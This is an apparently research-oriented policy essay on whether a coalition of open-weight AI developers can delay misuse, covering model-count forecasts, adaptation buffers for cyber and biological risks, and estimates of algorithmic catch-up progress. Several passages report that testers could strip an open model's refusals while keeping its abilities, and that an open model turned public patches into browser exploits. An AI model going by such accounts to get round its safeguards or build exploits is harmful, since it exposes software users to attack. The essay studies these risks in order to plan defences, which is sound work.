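Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's data on 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Most of the compute goes to the largest models. In 2023, models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90% of the total. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run each year would take between about 5% and 50% of all training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, drawing models of each size until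 the compute available for that size ran out. The median results are as follows.

| Year | Models released so far above 10^25 FLOP | Models released so far above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for 2028 are wide: 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, 45 to 148 above 10^26, and 7 to 35 new models near the largest run.

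The totals are cumulative, so they would rise even if developers released the same number of models every year. But the medians imply that the yearly additions also grow, from about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the largest run hardly changes. A coalition of all developers above a fixed amount of compute would therefore have to keep growing, whereas a coalition of only those near the frontier could stay about the same size.

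I would not put too much weight on that stability.

The stability is partly a result of the method, because the simulation draws the largest run's share of compute from the same range every year. There is some historical support for it, as developers released 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a separate projection, has a median of 11 such models in 2030. Its scenarios range from 3, if only one or two developers keep investing, to 56, if investment booms and spreads widely. The same scenarios give between about 60 and 500 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

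A coalition recruits developers, and there are fewer developers than models, which supports the hopeful view. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from only twelve developers. At the end of that year, it counted five laboratories at the frontier of computing capacity: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. Many of the models in these counts are closed, which also supports the hopeful view, because a coalition concerned with open weights could ignore them unless their developers decided to release them.

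However, the counts understate how quickly a fixed capability spreads. Both forecasts cover only notable models, so they miss more models further from the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 met its notability criteria. More importantly, better algorithms will let some developers use less than 10^25 FLOP to reach the capability that once required that much.

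### Whether misusers need the frontier

The main objection to the hopeful view is that a model good enough for a particular misuse stays good enough after the frontier advances. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2025 could give a novice decisive help with making a known pathogen. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 81 models above that amount of compute by the end of 2028, and three above 10^28 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then use less than a hundredth of the compute of those three, and its developer might be far behind the frontier and outside a coalition of leading developers.

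Supporters of a small coalition can reply that harm often depends on how capable attackers are relative to defenders, so an old model may become less dangerous as everyone's models improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their lead for defense, for example by offering security tools that find software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Even if the models stopped improving, these developers could run more copies of them or run them faster.

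This reply works best for cyberattacks. A flaw that a defender has already fixed is no use to an attacker, however capable the attacker's model is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so defenders with the best closed models have some time to look for flaws first. But defenders have to use those models, and customers that run old software, such as some hospitals, get little protection until they install the fixes.

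Attackers may also find different flaws from the ones defenders find. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) lists this among its open questions, along with how the balance would change if defenders got stronger AI before attackers did. A head start is worth more if similar models tend to find the same flaws, because a defender who searches first can then remove most of what an attacker would discover. It is worth less if the models find different flaws, since an attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

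The reply also applies in part to disinformation, and probably to fraud, because newer models can help platforms and banks detect what older models produce. Detection can be useful without catching everything, since much of this harm depends on reaching many people.

The argument that better models can defend against weaker ones is much less convincing for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. A better model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of others, and the attacker does not have to wait for that. The same problem applies to some smaller-scale harms. If someone uses an open model to make sexual images of a real person without consent, a better model can at most help to find and remove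 them afterwards.

So a coalition of a few frontier developers might be enough to address harms that defenders can counter in time with newer models, but not harms that an old model is still sufficient to cause. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare early to restrict their spread. A coalition concerned with such a capability would have to keep recruiting open-weight developers as they reached the level at which it first appeared, including developers far behind the frontier.

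## The view that coverage is temporary and should be judged by the time it buys

Even if dangerous capabilities eventually reach everyone who wants them, a coalition could still be worth having because it gives other people time to prepare. Programmers can repair software and governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials before an unprotected model appears. The value of the delay depends on how long those preparations take, so eighteen months is plenty if defenders need a year but not much if they need ten.

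In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to match the best ones an adaptation buffer, during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. She thinks this would fail because inspectors would have to watch more and more people as the capability got cheaper, as they would with a fixed limit on training compute. She also disagrees with open-source advocates who conclude that nothing needs to be done.

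Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can get better at forecasting which capabilities are coming, so that preparations start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, because limiting its spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

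Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period. They want large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results, by law if necessary. Governments could then use the period to control things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment, and pay leading developers to build defensive tools. Some of these tools would need special legal permission, for example to act on sensitive networks without human approval. Heim and Pilz also mention limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute as a way to buy time.

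Pilz and colleagues also advise developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, which conflicts with the coalition's plan to publish them. The coalition relies on its safeguards to hold the capability back after release. If the safeguards work, the buffer is the time before the first open release plus the coverage period.

### Finding and patching software flaws

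Software security provides an example of a buffer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix important software first.

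By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Repairs were slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The number was low partly because the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Companies fixing their own code were faster, and patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model that was already on sale.

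Users then have to install the patch. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives within the 90 days. This gives people time to update, but the patch can reveal the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), using GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to steal files from anyone who visited a malicious web page. This took about $1,000 of compute and worked on six recent Firefox releases. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, says that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, and that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed.

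A few months may be enough to find and patch flaws in well-maintained software and install the updates. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within the next few months. Some businesses will take much longer. Hacktron's *php2shell*, a security firm's account of a serious flaw in the web programming language PHP, notes that some systems stay vulnerable for months or years because their owners lack resources or can't take them offline.

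The buffer that began with Mythos Preview may have lasted a little under five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The testers could also weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's product, so independent confirmation would be useful.

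### Screening, detection and vaccines

For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease more widely, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert and offers these only as a sketch.

Screening is probably the most direct of these. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Pilz and colleagues point out that this could stop an attacker even after the necessary knowledge had spread. But it has the same weakness as a coalition of AI developers, since an attacker can look for the one supplier that does not screen.

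Monitoring would let health services respond sooner to an attack, though it wouldn't prevent one. Hospitals and governments would need equipment, treatments and vaccines, and some of these take years to prepare. Researchers have been trying for decades to develop a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples.

Neither Toner nor Pilz and colleagues estimate how long any of these measures would take, which is a serious gap in an argument about time. Covid-19 gives a rough idea of the time needed. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that had passed large trials in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most of the world took more than another year. Scientists also can't design a vaccine for a new pathogen until they know what it is, so extra months before an attack help mainly if people use them to build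 factories and stockpiles and to develop broad-spectrum treatments.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose an unprotected open model would normally appear five months after people discover a dangerous capability, a coalition delays it by another six months, and defenders start work immediately. The table uses invented figures for how long defences take.

| Type of misuse | Months needed for defence | Months exposed without the coalition | Months exposed with it |
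|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Releasing a pathogen | 60 | 55 | 49 |

The coalition removes six months of exposure in each case. For software this is most of the total exposure, but for the pathogen it is only about a ninth. In practice defences improve gradually, so the real difference would be less sharp.

Six months in which fewer people could start a pandemic would still be valuable. If one attack could kill millions, those months might matter more than everything the coalition achieved in software. But society would be nearly as vulnerable afterwards as before. A coalition worried about biology would therefore need a much longer coverage period or defences that people can build quickly, such as screening.

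Built-in safeguards seem better suited to biology than to software, although the delay they provide may be most valuable in software. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data without harming its unrelated abilities. But attackers and defenders find software flaws in much the same way, so a model that couldn't find them would be less useful to defenders and probably worse at programming.

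### The case against paying for delay

Before accepting this view, Kapoor and colleagues would want to know how much harm an open model adds. Their test for marginal risk has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. Next, the analyst shows what risk open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024, they applied this test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete, though they stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

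They also assessed two cases themselves, and judged the marginal risk from open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. On biology, they cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to dangerous information compared with the internet, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. That evidence is now old, and Toner quotes OpenAI's later statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

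Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring result on software depends on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. A buffer is one way to give defenders that access, so someone could accept the marginal-risk test and still want a delay.

Advocates of open models also argue that restrictions mostly burden honest people. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that security professionals complain they can't use the best closed models freely while criminals can use open ones with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Hugging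 Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, although a critic in the same article calls this overstated. Kapoor and colleagues add that some legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusively, needs models without safety filters.

I think this objection is stronger against built-in safeguards than against restrictions on closed models. A company with a closed model can check a customer's identity and offer a less restricted version, but a safeguard in published weights applies to everyone who can't remove it. That group may include many honest users and few skilled attackers. Supporters of delay can reply that they never expected to stop the most determined attackers, and that a coalition could leave a safeguard out of later models once defences had improved enough. Voluntary safeguards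 also avoid some of the burdens described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which notes that nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

### What would settle the disagreement

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, revisited his claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. He treated the warnings about cyber risks as a prediction that open models would soon cripple digital infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of this.

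After a wave of serious flaws and reported hacks in October, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down.

The flaw in PHP is a useful test because about 69% of websites with an identifiable server-side language use PHP. Hacktron found many attempts to exploit the flaw but no convincing public evidence of exploitation at scale by 26 October. This is some evidence for Lambert, but it doesn't show that the buffer was unnecessary. The danger may always have been smaller than people feared, or months of patching may have reduced it. It would help to know how often attackers used open models, and whether they did much more damage to software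 that defenders had not examined early.

The two sides also want evidence at different times. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to show that open models add to existing risks before concluding that they do. Toner is willing to start preparing based on trials that measure how much a model helps a novice, and she thought in 2025 that the warning about known pathogens was already clear enough. Waiting for proof of real attacks could use up the whole buffer, but acting on trials could waste resources on a threat that never becomes serious.

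### Why the buffer is hard to use

Nobody knows how long a buffer will last until it ends, and even then the measured length depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a different range for GLM-5.3.

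GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in the tests that Kumari describes, but it did much worse in Hacktron's. Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP and asked them to adapt it to a new target. Two closed models succeeded, in about three and a half and six hours, while GLM-5.3 failed after more than 20 hours. This doesn't overturn the other result, because Hacktron's test was a single task and the closed models included a later version of Mythos. But it suggests that the buffer may have lasted longer for difficult attacks.

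A buffer can also end without a new release if, as Toner warns, someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. Pilz and colleagues expect developers to miss some dangerous capabilities until a model is already in wide use, so preparations may start late.

Defenders may not use the time even if they have enough warning. OpenAI says they have only a narrow window, and it has announced $1 billion to support security professionals who work on critical infrastructure. But Fernholz reports that only thousands of professionals were in OpenAI's programme for defenders, and that the number of newly discovered flaws can exceed what they have the resources to fix. Pilz and colleagues doubt that AI developers will build enough defences unless governments pay for them or organise the work. A coalition could help by warning defenders before it releases a model,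 and it should plan around the shortest plausible buffer because defenders can't extend it.

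## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How short a buffer could be depends heavily on catch-up progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for an existing capability falls each year. If the factor is 3, a newcomer needs only a tenth of the original compute to match a model after about two years. If it is 10, this takes one year, and if it is 60, less than seven months. Anson Ho, who led two of the best-known studies of the question, reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. Including error bars, the estimates ranged from about 1.1 to 300 a year.

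Researchers usually call all of this algorithmic progress, which is slightly misleading. They can't see most developers' methods, so they measure everything that lets a model reach a given score with less compute, including better data and help from other models. They also use the term for how much further better methods take the leading developers on a given budget. That is hard to observe because nobody has trained a 2012 design at the scale of today's largest runs. Catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a given score, is what a coalition needs to know, and it is easier to observe because newer, cheaper models do match older ones.

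### Three ways to measure it

Retraining old and new designs side by side is the only method in which researchers know exactly what they changed. They count the operations each design needs to reach the same score and take the ratio. But large runs cost too much to repeat, so these experiments use tiny models, and they cover only published techniques. The old design can also look worse than it was if researchers tune it less carefully than the new one.

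Other researchers fit a statistical model to many existing systems. They assume a formula linking capability to training compute and release date, then estimate how much of the improvement compute can't explain. This approach includes large models, but compute budgets and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula may also be wrong. Ho assumed in one of his papers that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated.

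Finally, researchers can track the least compute used to reach each score. They go through the models that reached the score in order of release, keep each one that used less compute than all its predecessors, and fit a line to the models they kept. This method comes closest to answering a coalition's question, and it needs no theory of how models improve. But the line is often fitted to only a handful of models, so a single pair can distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

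The last two methods rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute, because many developers don't publish the figure. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason.

### From image classifiers to language models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work, starting with image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and found a faster rate, with the compute needed halving about every nine months. Pilz and colleagues used this rate for ImageNet.

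Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of roughly 2.8 a year and 22,000 over the whole period. People usually round the yearly factor to 3, the figure Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. With newer data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

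### The cheapest model at each score

Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, had believed the threefold figure. In December 2025 he checked it against newer models by tracking which one used the least training compute to reach each score, and found a much faster decline.

He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. His main analysis covered only models released between March 2023 and September 2025 that had reasonably reliable compute estimates. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he picked the models that had reached at least that score with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gave the factor by which the compute needed for that score fell each year.

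| Score reached | Models that set a new low | First and last of these | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023, July 2025 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024, July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024, September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January 2025, September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January 2025, September 2025 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 6 | February 2025, September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August 2025, September 2025 | 2.1 |

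The median factor over all the levels is 16 per year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the factors, using weights he chose and giving no weight to scores of 50 or more. This gave 57, which he rounded to 60, for a halving time of two months. When he included less certain compute estimates or kept only the most certain, most of his overall figures stayed between 10 and 100.

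The factor of 30,000 shows how the method can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, according to the estimates, but training had not become that much more efficient in a week. At the lowest scores, the line starts with GPT-4 because the data contain few older and weaker models, although a smaller model could probably have reached those scores first. Both problems make the line start too high and fall too steeply. Errors in the compute estimates also affect the result, because the method uses the lowest figures and so tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of the analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year, until Scher found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

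As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about an eleventh of the compute to train and did better on the benchmarks. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year, a saving of that size should take 7.1 months. The close match is reassuring, although Scher chose the pair partly because both models used close to the least training compute for their ability. The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, and generating that extra text offsets some of the saving in training.

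### Objections and a forecast

One critic objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of two models, and preferred the median.

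The critic also suggested giving separate figures for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. This seems sensible for a coalition, because if the first member to reach a capability uses more compute than it needs, an outsider may match it quickly without any progress in methods.

The results also varied widely. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the factor for individual score levels ranged from 1.15 to over 19,000, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that nobody could be confident in a particular number, but argued that most of the results were well above 3. The critic also thought 3 was too low.

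Scher estimated that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 20 over the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He based a specific forecast on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. He expected someone to reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the same date in 2026. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. This implies a fall by a factor of 12.7, though the critic thought that benchmark scores would exaggerate the true rate.

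The date has passed, but a score of 65 on the index may no longer mean the same thing. Scher expected the index's makeup to change as people put AI to new uses, while the critic's forecast assumed that the index would behave fairly regularly. A fair test needs a score on the 2025 version of the index and a decent compute estimate for the lowest-compute model that could have qualified.

### Estimates from combined benchmarks and from prices

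Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(a_b(K_m − D_b))

where K_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can then have comparable capability figures without having taken the same tests, provided that enough other models link the tests together.

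To turn capabilities into a rate of progress, they assumed that

K_m = k ln F_m + q

where F_m is training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and q represents the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δq/k). Their estimates were 0.297 for Δq and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6.

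The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families, all from Meta, with four models each. Llama and Llama 2 gave factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20 because its k was smaller. A smaller k means that compute adds less to capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

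The paper leaves out distilled models in order to measure how capability relates to a model's own training compute. Scher objected that this is the wrong choice for measuring catch-up, because newcomers will use existing models whenever they can. He is surely right in the case of a coalition. An appendix to the paper tracks the model that needed the least training compute at each capability level, much as Scher did, and gives a central estimate of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

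Another statistical study, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), produced a lower estimate. Ho's review gives that estimate as 3, while *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 3.5.

Prices are a rougher guide to how fast compute requirements fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examined what people pay to run models at a given level of benchmark performance. It compared only open models, so that competition between sellers would distort the results less, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. It found an improvement of about 3 times a year. But this measures the efficiency of using models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, attributes most of it to distillation. As the best models improve, their small distilled versions improve too and reach levels that once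 required a large model. A company that sells a cheap model may have trained an expensive one first, so falling prices don't show how much compute an independent newcomer would need.

### Reasons to distrust every estimate

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. He suggests his guess could easily change from day to day, and he doesn't think anyone should state a particular figure with confidence.

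The rate is hard to estimate because too few models have a known release date, a good compute estimate and a score on a test that stayed informative for years. There is also too little public data to work out a trend for post-training, which is a serious gap because much recent progress has come from teaching models to reason. The only yearly figure found for post-training, a factor of 3 from Anthropic, was an informal estimate with no supporting reasoning.

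Developers can also train specifically for the benchmarks, which makes scores rise faster than real ability. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of high estimates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. It may matter more for a coalition, because a newcomer's small model might match a safeguarded one on popular mathematics and coding tests and still be much worse at tasks like troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. The newcomer has little commercial reason to train for such tasks, so the gap in dangerous capability could close more slowly than the gap in scores. Most of the high estimates come from general benchmarks, so some of them probably overstate the threat.

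Ho thinks the compute needed for a given capability likely falls severalfold each year. Results from quite different methods support this, as does a direct comparison of two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU test. Ho estimates a yearly factor of between 2 and 5 from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in the GPT models.

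Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some methods save more compute in larger training runs.

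### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach and colleagues retrained small language models to test how gains depend on scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, a design that handles text one token at a time and was common before the transformer appeared in 2017. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (An earlier version of the paper, which Ho quotes, gave 6.3 and 26.) The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

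The mathematics is fairly simple. For each design, the researchers fitted

L − 1.9 = A C^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is its floor and C is the compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose an LSTM trained with C operations reaches some loss, and a transformer reaches the same loss with C/f(C). Then f(C), the gain in efficiency, is proportional to

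C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

and almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

Later refinements of the transformer, by contrast, save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The researchers built a "retro" version without four of them, including newer ways of encoding word order, and both it and the modern version had an exponent of about 0.089. Together, all the changes since the LSTM also save less than their separate gains predict. In the small runs, multiplying those gains gives a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

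Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. MosaicML's cheaper recipe for GPT-3 follows this principle, known as the Chinchilla rule. The rule saves little compute in small runs and more as runs get larger.

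Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year since 2012. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent innovations, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the total. The earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and found a total gain of over 20,000-fold.

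The LSTM experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, so the result extrapolates two straight lines over at least four more orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total gain in 2023 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The researchers did no experiments on data and didn't cover post-training, and their best estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. So the paper doesn't establish the size of the gain, but it gives good reason to think the gain varies with scale.

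### What a small newcomer gains

If most measured progress came from using a few methods in ever larger runs, the compute needed for a fixed capability may not keep falling at the high yearly rate measured in the past. A developer that switched to the transformer in 2018 and then only made larger versions of it would seem to improve its methods every year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with its own first transformer. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

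A newcomer trying to match a recent safeguarded model can't save compute by switching to the transformer or by dividing compute better between size and text, because the model's developer already uses a transformer and has presumably divided compute sensibly. The newcomer has to rely on whatever people have discovered since the model came out, and the evidence from pre-training suggests that may be rather little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the total gain from better core methods since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The essay was written quickly by a self-described non-expert, but much of the estimate follows the MIT experiments.

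New discoveries may also help small training runs less than large ones. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^25 FLOP, and its advantage grows with scale as the transformer's did. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cut compute by a factor of only 2.8. The compute needed for a dangerous capability would then fall more slowly if developers first reached it with a modest run than if they first reached it with an enormous one. This is somewhat reassuring for a coalition worried about capabilities that first appear in modest runs, although those capabilities take little compute to begin with.

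Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from the earlier version of the MIT paper that efficiency at the leading developers' rising level of compute improved by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it improved by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that improvement came from the switch to the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the MIT results similarly, as improvement by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

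Forethought argues that if efficiency improves slowly when nobody can train larger models, the draft treaty's fixed limit on training compute would last longer than its drafters feared, and there would be less need to restrict research. The same reasoning weakens the claim that falling compute requirements will soon defeat a voluntary coalition, but only somewhat, because a coalition doesn't limit anyone's compute. Other developers would keep running large experiments and finding methods that work at scale, and some of those methods would reach newcomers.

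Some methods outside the MIT experiments also seem to favour large developers. Forethought cites work in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, save more compute in larger runs. The MIT group had assumed that they halve the compute needed at every scale. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better with larger models, because training can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds. It calls the evidence suggestive but inconclusive.

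### Why better data and distillation may help it anyway

Better data seem to help small models at least as much as large ones. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different pairings of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

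The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, with a trained classifier choosing text likely to improve a model. Changing both the recipe and the text gave a combined factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, much less than the product of the separate gains. It is also well below the usual figure of 3 a year, and Patel and Han suggest this is partly because their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

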